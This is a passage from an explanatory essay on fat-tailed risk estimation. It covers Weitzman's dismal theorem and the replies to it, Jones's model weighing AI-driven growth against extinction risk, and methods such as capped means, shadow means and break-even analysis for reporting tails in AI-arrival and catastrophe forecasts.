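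Tetlock and his co-authors also argue that precaution depends on probabilities, whether or not anyone states them. If probabilities don't count, they write, anyone with a worst-case story could veto genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. Taleb holds that uncertainty makes precaution easy, and gives the example of a passenger who doubts the pilot and gets off the plane. But a passenger loses little by getting off, and society can't pay to prevent every disaster that someone can imagine.

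Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, answered with a formula. If P(x) is the probability of a loss above x, the expected loss from events above a threshold K is

K × P(K) + the integral of P(x) from K to infinity.

The tail's contribution to the mean loss is the sum of two terms. The first is the threshold where the tail begins times the probability of exceeding it, which tournaments can estimate. The second is the expected excess over the threshold, counting losses below it as zero. For a Pareto loss with an exponent of 1.1, the second term is ten times larger than the first. Taleb and colleagues note that a small error in a tail probability can correspond to a huge error in the size of the loss. At that exponent, the loss with a 1% chance of being exceeded is 66 times the minimum loss, and the loss with a 0.5% chance is 124 times the minimum.

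Taleb and colleagues are right that a good record on probabilities doesn't show skill at estimating sizes. But the expected loss from a disaster is its probability multiplied by the average loss if it happens, so the same percentage error in either factor has the same effect. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a US president would have done differently in the autumn of 2019 if briefings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. If the average loss in a pandemic is finite, that revision multiplies the expected loss by ten, which is a bigger change than moving from the lightest to the heaviest tail in the Pareto table. Taleb and colleagues chose a much smaller revision, from 15% to 17% for a conflict in the South China Sea, and doubt that it would change any practical decision.

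The weak point in Tetlock's example is that the tournaments provide no evidence that forecasters can tell a 1% risk from a 10% one. Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are good statistical reasons to expect the benefits of their methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody knows how quickly this happens.

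## What did economists conclude when fat tails made expected losses infinite?

A loss in dollars can't exceed everything people own, so its mean is finite. Economists often measure harm by lost utility instead, where utility is a number for how good a level of consumption is. Their usual formula for utility has no lower limit, so a small chance of near-total ruin can make the expected loss infinite. Climate economists argued over this problem for years, after Martin Weitzman published what he called the dismal theorem. (They call heavy tails "fat".)

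### The dismal theorem in steps

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, considers consumption about two centuries from now, after climate damage. C is that consumption as a multiple of today's, and Y is the logarithm of C. With constant relative risk aversion, marginal utility, the value of one more unit of consumption, is C^(−η), where η measures risk aversion. If η is 2, a common choice, halving consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable.

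What people would give up today for one guaranteed extra unit of consumption in the future is

β × the mean of C^(−η) = β × the mean of exp(−ηY),

where β discounts the future. If Y follows a bell curve with a known mean μ and standard deviation s, this equals β × exp(−ημ + η²s²/2), which is finite.

But nobody knows s. Weitzman treats everything people have learned about the climate and the economy as if it were n observations of Y. Before seeing them, the analyst gives each possible s a weight proportional to s^(−k), where k reflects prior knowledge. Combining these weights with the data and averaging over s turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution. Far from the centre, its density follows a power law, shrinking in proportion to |Y − μ|^(−(n+k)), because the analyst can't rule out a very wide bell curve.

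As Y falls, marginal utility grows exponentially, while the probability of such a low Y shrinks only as a power. The product of the two eventually grows without limit, so expected marginal utility is infinite no matter how many observations there are. The result doesn't depend on starting with a bell curve, and it holds for any utility function whose relative risk aversion stays above some positive number.

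Weitzman credits the first example of this kind to the econometrician John Geweke. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, summarises Geweke's 2001 note, in which expected utility is finite at every level of risk aversion (η) if consumption is lognormal with a known mean and variance. If the analyst has to learn the mean and variance from data, expected utility is infinitely negative unless η is exactly 1. Geweke therefore called the existence of expected utility "fragile".

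To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a minimum level of consumption, below which people die. He derives it from a parameter λ, which measures how much extra consumption people need to accept a small risk of death. If λ is 100, a person needs 1% more consumption to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk. With η at 2, the minimum is 1/(1 + λ) of today's consumption, or about 1% when λ is 100. A λ of 100 is roughly the value for one human life. Weitzman thinks the value for civilisation is much higher, and a λ of 1,000 gives a minimum of about 0.1%. The formal theorem is that expected marginal utility grows without limit as λ does.

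The table shows how much the floor matters in an example where future consumption is centred on today's level, the observed standard deviation of its logarithm is 1, η is 2, k is 1 and there is no discounting. It gives expected marginal utility as a multiple of today's marginal utility.

| Lowest possible consumption | s known exactly | s estimated from 50 observations | s estimated from 10 observations |
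|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of today's | 7.4 | 8.8 | 22 |
| 0.1% of today's | 7.4 | 9.0 | 69 |
| One millionth of today's | 7.4 | 9.0 | 61,000 |
| No limit | 7.4 | infinite | infinite |

The analyst's choice of floor largely determines the answer with 10 observations but hardly matters with 50, unless the floor is removed altogether. In the 50-observation column, the contributions to the mean shrink as consumption falls and start growing again only below a ten-billionth of today's level, when the whole world would be consuming less than $10,000 a year. The infinity therefore comes from applying the utility formula to an economy that could not exist.

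### Which conditions does the theorem need?

William Nordhaus, who built the best-known economic model of climate change, objected that a fat tail alone is not enough to make the expected loss infinite. In his simplified version, the probability density of consumption c near zero is proportional to c^k. Here k is a different exponent from the earlier one, and a smaller k means a fatter tail. Expected marginal utility is infinite only if risk aversion is at least k + 1. If k is 1.5, for example, it is finite when risk aversion is 2 and infinite when risk aversion is 3.

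Nordhaus estimated how fat the tail is from falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For falls of more than about 15%, the chance of exceeding a given size followed a power law with an exponent of 4.22. Nordhaus concluded that expected losses would be infinite only if risk aversion were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

This is reassuring only if the largest disasters follow the same curve as the rest. For falls of more than 70%, the estimated exponent was 2.36, give or take 0.75. Because Nordhaus measured the slope of the cumulative probability, the result is infinite if risk aversion is above that exponent. Risk aversion is usually set at 2, and the margin of error includes exponents below that. The most extreme observations all came from Liberia. National disasters may also be a poor guide to global ones, because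 a ruined country can still trade and receive aid.

Nordhaus also distinguishes weak tail dominance, where the tail affects which policy is best, from strong tail dominance, where there is no best policy. Suppose a city decides how far buildings must be from a fault line by considering only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance per year, and gets 100 metres. It then repeats the analysis with cutoffs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the distance levels off, tail dominance is weak and the city can still choose a best distance. If the distance goes to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres and keeps growing, tail dominance is strong. Nordhaus finds no convincing evidence that climate change is a case of strong tail dominance.

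The theorem contains no policy choice. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, they might make the expected loss infinite, but this wouldn't affect any decision because the loss would be the same whatever people did.

In another reply, Costello, Neubert, Polasky and Solow (2010) showed in *Bounded Uncertainty and Climate Change Economics* that expected losses become finite if the uncertain temperature response has a finite upper limit. Nordhaus suggests a limit of about 12°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide, based on 400,000 years of ice-core data. He treats this estimate as an upper bound because warming also released carbon dioxide over that period, so the correlation between the two should overstate carbon dioxide's effect on temperature.

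Weitzman had already argued that the loss of welfare could be practically unlimited even if temperature had a physical limit, because nobody knows how much damage extreme warming would do.

### When a thin tail justifies more action

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, limits marginal utility to avoid infinite expected losses. Zero consumption usually means death, which is extremely bad, but Pindyck sees no reason to treat it as infinitely bad. With this limit, a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending on prevention than a fat-tailed one.

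Pindyck compares an exponential and a Pareto distribution for warming by the end of the century, each with about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. The chance of at least 10°C is 0.7% under the exponential and 4.1% under the Pareto. In this example, warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its original level, so 10°C cuts it by 91%. With risk aversion at 2, marginal utility is (1 + T)². The table uses Pindyck's formulas to show mean marginal utility if marginal utility stops rising at a given temperature.

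| Marginal utility stops rising at | Exponential (thin tail) | Pareto (fat tail) |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| No limit | 13.0 | infinite |

The thin-tailed exponential curve gives the higher value when the limit is below about 10°C, because it puts more probability on moderate warming. It gives a 22% chance of at least 3°C, compared with 16% for the Pareto. Which curve gives the higher value depends on Pindyck's choice of curves and limit, but the result shows that the type of tail alone can't determine how much a society should spend.

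Pindyck adds that climate change is not the only possible catastrophe. If a society faced twelve threats and would pay 10% of its income to remove any one of them, it could not pay 120% to remove them all. An analysis that considers only one threat will therefore usually exaggerate what people should spend on it. Weitzman's list of comparable threats includes pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems".

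### Weitzman's rejoinder

In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) accepted that nobody would give up all their income to prevent warming, and called the infinity "a side show". He wrote that the main issue was that the finite answer could still depend heavily on how the analyst removed the infinity.

Weitzman fitted a Pareto curve and a bell curve to the upper half of estimates of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both curves put 50% of the probability above 3°C and 15% above 4.5°C, but the chance of at least 10°C of warming is 1.4% on the Pareto curve and less than one in a million on the bell curve. The three curves fitted to Lifland's forecast similarly diverge beyond the 90th percentile.

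Weitzman agreed with Nordhaus that a fat temperature tail has little effect on its own. A common damage formula puts the loss from 10°C of warming at only 19% of output. If the economy grows by 2% a year for two centuries, that loss leaves output at 44 times today's level instead of 55, which is equivalent to growing at 1.9% a year. With damage that mild, extreme warming hardly affects the analysis, whatever its probability. But Weitzman argued that nobody had good evidence for the 19% figure.

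The choice of formula can matter even without uncertainty about temperature. The standard approach treats warming as a percentage cut in consumption, so richer societies can make up for it with more goods. If warming harms things that money can't easily replace, such as health and biodiversity, the same model recommends much deeper emission cuts. Weitzman had already pointed out in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) that Nordhaus's own model used constant relative risk aversion, so if that formula gave absurd results for catastrophes, Nordhaus's results were also open to doubt.

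Nordhaus and Weitzman also disagreed about whether people could see a climate disaster coming in time to reverse it, which would make a fat tail much less troubling. Nordhaus thought people could learn as the climate warmed and correct course. Weitzman replied that about 40% of the extra carbon dioxide would still be in the air a thousand years after emissions stopped.

### Tail or utility function?

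Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reviewed these criticisms and found those about utility most convincing. A more general model can address the objections that the theorem omits policy or that its tail is too fat. But the economist still has to decide how bad a catastrophe is for society, which is partly an ethical question. Millner also argued that the usual welfare formulas are poorly suited to catastrophes that change the size of the population.

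Expected losses are infinite only if the tail is fat enough and the utility function has no lower limit. Limiting utility above and below makes them finite for every possible distribution, whereas thinning the tail does so only if the tail becomes thin enough for the chosen level of risk aversion. The utility function is therefore the better explanation for the infinite losses.

A limit on utility doesn't make the answer reliable, though. Weitzman works out what a society should pay to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, with λ at 1,000 and risk aversion at 2. The answer is 83% of its consumption. In this example, the share worth paying is

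pλ / (1 + pλ),

where p is the probability of the catastrophe. Lowering λ to 100 reduces the share from 83% to 33%, and so does lowering p to 0.05%.

Because no loss can be worse than the limit, the only part of the tail that still matters is the total probability of reaching it, not the tail's shape beyond that point. Evidence about the climate can affect that probability, but it can't determine λ.

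### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones applied the same utility function to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction each year it is used. Society chooses how many years to use AI. Extinction has a utility of zero, and a year of life is currently worth about six times a year's consumption.

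Society should stop when the value of a year of life reaches 10 times a year's consumption, where 10 is the growth rate divided by the annual risk. How soon that happens depends on risk aversion.

| Risk aversion | Years of AI use | Final consumption, as a multiple of today's | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

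Raising risk aversion from 1 to 2, both ordinary values in economics, reduces the acceptable risk from one in three to about one in 23, even with the same forecasts of AI's abilities and dangers.

With logarithmic utility, consumption can become valuable enough to justify almost any risk. If risk aversion is above 1, however, utility has an upper limit, so even infinite consumption has a finite value, and the infinite expected output in Roodman's growth model would have a finite expected utility. Under the same assumptions, a society offered infinite consumption at once should accept at most a 14% chance of extinction if risk aversion is 2, and 8% if it is 3. Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI would greatly extend their lives, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption.

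Jones's model of AI and Weitzman's model use the same utility formula. With risk aversion above 1, utility has a ceiling as consumption rises, which limits the benefits of AI in Jones's model, but no floor as consumption approaches zero, which made expected losses infinite in Weitzman's. Jones avoids the infinite loss because the disaster in his model is extinction, with a utility of zero, rather than survival with almost no consumption.

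### Fanaticism and the price of refusing it

Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if even a tiny chance of an extreme outcome can outweigh any ordinary consideration. Nordhaus gives an example using Weitzman's utility function, in which people could spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that would reduce consumption to zero if it hit. With risk aversion above 1, the function implies they should pay even if the chance of a collision is 10^(−1,000,000). Nobody could check a probability that small, so whoever chose the estimate would in effect decide how the money was spent.

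Refusing to be fanatical also means turning down some gambles that look good. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas imagine someone who is sure of one more year of happy life and is offered a series of trades. Each trade multiplies the number of years by ten but makes the chance of getting them 0.1% smaller. Every trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the person has given up a certain year for about a 2 in 10^22 chance of living 10^50,000 years.

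Someone who accepts every trade, and concludes from them that the final gamble is better than the certain year, is fanatical, or "reckless" in Beckstead and Thomas's terms. Anyone who thinks the final gamble is worse has to reject at least one trade or give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Someone with a bounded utility function will reject one of the trades, which Beckstead and Thomas call "timidity". In Jones's model with risk aversion at 2, a society that already consumes 143 times as much as today should refuse a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction even in exchange for infinite consumption. Many people would accept that conclusion about extinction, but timidity is harder to accept when the gain is more lives saved. Once the number of lives is large enough, someone following a timid rule won't accept even a slightly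 lower chance of success to save a billion times as many.

Timid rules can also make a choice depend on things it doesn't affect. If the total value of the universe has a ceiling, saving a million people adds less when the universe already contains a lot of happiness. Whether to take a gamble on Earth could then depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, or on whether happy beings live in a distant galaxy.

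Ignoring every probability below some threshold doesn't avoid the problem either. An analyst can divide a 1 in 10,000 risk into a hundred risks of 1 in a million, so whether it counts depends on how the analyst groups the outcomes. Weitzman objected to the same practice in climate economics, where analysts set small and imprecise probabilities to exactly zero.

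## How can a report show a tail it cannot verify?

Rounding a small probability down to zero hides the tail, and averaging over the tail lets a guess determine the headline figure. A forecaster can avoid both problems by publishing the figures that don't depend on the far tail and showing how the others change with the assumptions about it.

### Percentiles and a horizon

The simplest such report gives several percentiles and the probability that the event happens after a stated date or never. The forecasting website Metaculus comes close to doing this. Its question *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly* (2020) has a range of dates that ends in December 2199, but forecasters can also put probability after that date. In February 2025, the community's median was April 2030, its quartiles were October 2026 and April 2038, and 1.7% of the probability lay beyond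 2199.

Nobody knows where that 1.7% lies. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the site does not define or collect a probability density outside the range. If the outcome falls there, it scores forecasters only on the total probability they put beyond the bound, as in a yes-or-no question. Deciding whether the 1.7% means 2250, the year 3000 or never therefore doesn't improve a forecaster's score. Counted from 2025, the 1.7% adds 3 years to the mean wait if all the late arrivals come just after 2199, 17 years if their average date is the year 3000, and 17,000 years if they are a million years away. Forecasters can't avoid the problem by answering 0%, because Metaculus requires at least 0.1% above an open bound.

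The share beyond the horizon is uncertain. Metaculus had shown 2.7% in December 2024, when the median was January 2032. The share also depends on the site's choice of curve. Forecasters on Metaculus combine up to five logistic curves. Metaculus' *Numerical question updates* says these replaced bell curves because they have "slightly less punishing tail behavior". If a forecaster puts the upper quartile ten years after the median, the chance of a date more than 50 years after the median is 0.41% on a logistic curve and 0.04% on a bell curve.

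The tail can also disappear when someone reuses the forecast. The programming library Ergo, which reads Metaculus forecasts, leaves out the part of the distribution outside the question's range, according to its documentation. With 1.7% of the probability out of range, omitting it makes the mean two to three years earlier than counting it at 2199 would. By December 2026, the headline on Metaculus was a single date, 15 April 2030.

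A horizon is most useful when it matches readers' plans, and few readers plan as far ahead as 2199. Probabilities of arrival after 2050 and after 2100 would help more people, and a separate probability for "never" would remove the largest ambiguity.

### The mean at every cap

A forecaster who wants to publish a mean can cap it and state the cap. Plotting the capped mean against the cap is better, because readers may care about different horizons. *On the restricted mean survival time curve in survival analysis* (Pfeffer, Zhao and colleagues, 2016), a medical statistics paper, gives such a curve a simultaneous confidence band, which is a margin of error meant to hold at every cap at once. In an AI forecast, this kind of band would cover only simulation error, so it could be very narrow even though the curve depends on a guess.

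The shape of the plot is more informative. The table shows how many years each doubling of the cap adds to the capped mean, for the three curves fitted to Lifland's December forecast (with the log-logistic shape rounded to 1).

| Cap moves from | Weibull | Lognormal | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 years away | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| 200 to 400 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| 400 to 800 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
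| 800 to 1,600 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 4.5 |

On the Weibull curve, the cap hardly affects the mean once it is 400 years away, so a forecaster who believes that curve can report its mean without much worry. The log-logistic mean rises by about 4.5 years each time the cap doubles, without limit, so any single figure for it depends on the cap chosen. The lognormal mean is finite, but a plot would have to extend past a thousand years to show it leveling off.

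If there is some probability that the event never happens, it is easy to spot on such a plot, because the line eventually rises at a constant slope equal to that probability.

However, the Weibull line flattens because the forecaster chose a Weibull, and the plot can't show whether the real tail is as thin as the Weibull's.

### Several curves instead of one

A report can repeat the calculation with several distribution families and print the results side by side. For Lifland's forecast, this would show that the three means nearly agree when capped at 2100, but the log-logistic mean is infinite without a cap.

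It is tempting to combine the three into one number by giving each family a weight. This works for probabilities, percentiles and capped means, but not for the uncapped mean. The mean of a weighted mixture is the weighted sum of the separate means,

mean = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃,

so if any family with a positive weight has an infinite mean, the total is infinite. A forecaster who is 99.9999% sure that the log-logistic is wrong still gets an infinite answer. Evidence doesn't help, because it can shrink a weight but not make it zero unless the family rules out what happened.

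Restricting the list to families with finite means doesn't solve the problem either. If Lifland's 90th percentile had been 2084 instead of 2085, the log-logistic mean would have been finite, at about 1,660 years. A mixture that gives that curve a weight of 1% and splits the rest equally between the Weibull and the lognormal has a mean of about 42 years, 17 of which come from the log-logistic.

Averaging curves can even produce an infinite mean when each curve's own mean is finite. A lognormal's mean is proportional to exp(σ²/2), which is finite for every σ. But if a forecaster is unsure of σ and gives it an exponential distribution, exp(σ²/2) grows faster than the weights shrink, so the average over all values of σ is infinite. Weitzman's dismal theorem relies on the same effect, with bell curves of unknown width.

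Side-by-side results also have a weakness, because the forecaster chooses which curves to compare. Curves that pass through the same median and 90th percentile will agree near those points, but their agreement is little evidence that the points are right.

### The shadow mean

Some quantities have a known maximum so far beyond the data that the tail looks unlimited. A pandemic can't kill more people than are alive, but no recorded pandemic has come close to that number. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, propose a way to use the maximum when estimating the mean. They call the result the shadow mean because it is not visible in the data.

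Let Y be the quantity, L its lower limit and H its maximum. The first step is to stretch Y into a new variable with no maximum:

Z = L − H × ln((H − Y) / (H − L)).

The transformation barely changes values far below the maximum, H. If H is 7.7 billion people and L is small, a death toll of 100 million becomes 100.7 million, but a toll of 3.85 billion, half the world's population, becomes 5.3 billion. As the original value Y approaches H, the transformed value Z goes to infinity.

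The second step is to fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the values of Z above a threshold, which gives a scale σ and a shape ξ. This is now legitimate, since Z really is unlimited. The last step converts back with Y = H − (H − L) × exp((L − Z)/H). If the threshold is L, α = 1/ξ and c = ασ/H, the mean of Y above the threshold is

L + (H − L) × e^c × c^α × Γ(1 − α, c),

where Γ(s, c) is the incomplete gamma function, the integral of u^(s−1) × e^(−u) from c to infinity. The answer is finite even when α is below 1, in which case Z has an infinite mean.

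Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied the method to 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed at least 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. They fitted the tail above 200,000 deaths, which covers about 25 epidemics, and found a shape parameter of 1.62, or an α of 0.62. With the maximum set at 7.7 billion deaths, the shadow mean for epidemics above the threshold is 20.1 million deaths, compared with a plain average of 13.9 million. Using the shadow mean for these epidemics raises the average across all 72 from 4.9 million to 7 million.

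These figures are uncertain. The shape has a standard error of 0.52. Lowering the shape by one standard error gives a shadow mean of about 5 million, and raising it by one gives about 51 million. The 20.1 million also depends on a rescaled σ of about 211,000. Using the scale fitted to the tail, about 1.17 million, directly in the 2015 formula gives roughly 57 million.

The choice of curve is also disputable. In *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, Corral (2020) fitted a lognormal to the same 72 epidemics and found that it described them about as well. Corral then drew 72 random values from the fitted lognormal, and they reproduced the patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of an infinite mean. A power law adequately described only the 21 largest epidemics, and its exponent kept rising as the threshold rose, as it would if the data were lognormal.

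Corral stresses that a lognormal has a finite mean. But with Corral's parameters, that mean is about 25 million deaths, and more than half of it comes from epidemics that would kill more than 7.7 billion people. Capping the toll of each of those epidemics at 7.7 billion lowers the mean to 14 million. A forecaster who prefers the lognormal therefore still needs to set a maximum death toll.

World population is a good maximum for war deaths because people can count it. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) reports that raising the maximum from 7.2 to 9 billion moved the shadow mean for large wars only from 36.9 to 40.4 million deaths. When the tail exponent α is below 1, the shadow mean grows roughly in proportion to H^(1−α), where H is the maximum, so with the paper's α of about 0.63, a tenfold higher maximum would multiply the mean by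 about 2.4. This sensitivity is tolerable when the maximum is known to within a factor of two. Davidson and Houlden's limit on AI software efficiency ranges over ten orders of magnitude, and with the same α, moving the maximum across that range would multiply the mean by several thousand.

With its shape rounded to 1, the log-logistic example is already a generalised Pareto curve with α = 1 and σ = 6.5, so the method applies directly. The shadow mean is 13.8 years if the latest possible arrival date is 2100, 29.0 years if it is 3000, and 73.9 years if it is a million years away. Each figure falls between the truncated and capped means for the same limit. (With the same tail parameters, truncation gives the lower mean here, although Taleb and Cirillo write that it gives the higher one.) The smooth transformation avoids the abrupt edge that truncation leaves, but the mean still depends on the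 limit.

### Worst cases for a smooth tail

A forecaster can also look for the worst result under any reasonable tail curve instead of choosing one. *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models* (Lam and Mottet, 2015) assumes only that the density is convex beyond some threshold, meaning that it falls ever more gently and has no late bumps. The lognormal, Weibull, Pareto and most other familiar curves have this property far enough out. The method needs three numbers that can be estimated from data near the threshold: the probability beyond it, and the density's height and slope there. A computer then searches all convex tails for the one with the worst result.

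Lam and Mottet tried this on 2,156 Danish fire losses from the 1980s. An insurer wants the expected payout of a contract that covers the part of each loss between 50 and 200 million kroner, but only seven losses were above 50 million. A generalised Pareto fit gives a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.23 million kroner, while the worst-case method gives an upper bound of 1.99 million. Lam and Mottet recommend the fitted curve to someone who needs only the order of magnitude, and the bound to someone who needs a guarantee.

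They also tested both methods on simulated data, drawing 200 values from a lognormal distribution and estimating the probability that a value falls in various distant intervals. Over 100 repetitions, the worst-case bounds held at least 94% of the time. The upper limits from the fitted curve, which were meant to hold 95% of the time, held between 37% and 62% of the time. But the worst-case bounds were loose, and for the most distant interval the average bound was more than 600 times the true probability.

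The method gives no bound for an uncapped mean. Lam and Mottet prove that the worst case over convex tails is infinite if the payoff grows like any positive power of the outcome.

The log-logistic curve, with its shape rounded to 1, has its 90th percentile in mid-2084. If the density is convex, it can't fall faster after that date than it is falling then, so it can't drop below a straight line that reaches zero in 2117. The triangle under that line contains 2.5% of the probability. The other 7.5% can lie arbitrarily far in the future, if it is spread thinly enough that the density never rises. Convexity therefore limits the chance of arrival after the year 3000 to 7.5%. With no assumption about shape, the limit would be 10%. The log-logistic curve itself gives a chance of 0.7%.

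Even this weak assumption can fail if progress might stall for decades. The density could then have a second peak after the stall, and a threshold placed before that peak would give a bound that is too low.

### How heavy would the tail have to be?

A decision-maker can use break-even analysis instead of estimating the tail. This means working out how heavy the tail must be to change the decision, then asking whether a tail that heavy is credible.

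Suppose a regulator is considering a rule to prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks, and complying with it would cost companies $200 million a year. The regulator estimates a 10% chance each year of an attack that does more than $1 billion in damage, and expects the rule to halve that chance. The rule would then prevent an average of 0.05 such attacks a year, so it is worth its cost if their average damage is more than $4 billion. If losses above $1 billion follow a Pareto distribution with tail exponent α, their average is α/(α − 1) billion dollars, which is above 4 if α is below 1.33.

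A maximum loss changes the break-even exponent, but not by much unless the maximum is low.

| Largest possible loss | Rule is worth its cost if α is below |
|---|---|
| No limit | 1.33 |
| $1 trillion | 1.29 |
| $100 billion | 1.20 |
| $10 billion | 0.78 |

The expected loss is far more sensitive. At an exponent of 1.1, it is $11 billion with no limit and $4.7 billion with a limit of $100 billion. The regulator would approve the rule in both cases, so it doesn't have to settle which assumption is right.

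Exponents below 1.33 are not absurd for harms that spread through networks, since Cirillo and Taleb's fits give exponents of about 0.6 for wars and pandemics. Data on cyberattacks could not soon settle whether their exponent is below 1.33. The standard error of an estimated Pareto exponent is about α/√n, so telling 1.33 from 1.5 would take roughly 300 attacks that each did more than $1 billion in damage.

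The regulator might do better to ask experts about the $4 billion average. For example, nine attacks that each do $1.5 billion in damage and one that does $26.5 billion average $4 billion. Security experts can discuss whether one large attack in ten might be that bad, and what it would look like, more easily than they can discuss an exponent.

Other inputs can matter as much as the tail. If the annual chance of a large attack is 5%, the average loss must be $8 billion and the exponent must be below 1.14. If the chance is 20%, an exponent below 2 is enough. A regulator should therefore vary the probability and the exponent together.

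Break-even analysis is most useful when the answer is extreme. If the rule cost $60 million a year, any exponent below 6 would justify it, and the regulator could ignore the dispute about heavy tails. If it cost $5 billion, the exponent would have to be below 1.01 to justify it, even with no maximum loss. At $200 million, the break-even exponent is in the range where informed people disagree, so the analysis can't settle the decision, but it does show that the decision depends on their disagreement about the exponent.

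### A specimen

If a government's adviser on a monitoring programme shared the beliefs in Lifland's December forecast, the adviser might report them as follows. The programme's costs are invented.

> As of 30 December 2025, and assuming no deliberate slowdown, the median forecast for the arrival of an Automated Coder is mid-2032, with a 10th percentile of mid-2027 and a 90th percentile of 2085. The chance that it arrives after 2100 or never is about 8%, which is a judgement, and no data support any split between the two. If every date after 2100, and "never", counts as 2100, the mean is between mid-2042 and early 2043 on Weibull, lognormal and log-logistic curves through the median and the 90th percentile. Moving one more percentage point of probability beyond 2100 would make the mean up to nine months later. Without a cap, the mean is 2048, 2054 or infinite on those curves respectively,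 and infinite on any curve that allows a chance of never. None of these means is intended to be quoted as the forecast. The monitoring programme costs $1 million a year until arrival. Before discounting, a permanent system for $25 million would be cheaper if the latest tenth of arrivals were on average more than about 155 years away. That average is 122 years on the Weibull curve and 192 on the lognormal, so the choice depends on a part of the forecast that nobody can check. At a discount rate of 5%, the programme costs less than $8 million on all three curves, so it is cheaper than the permanent system.
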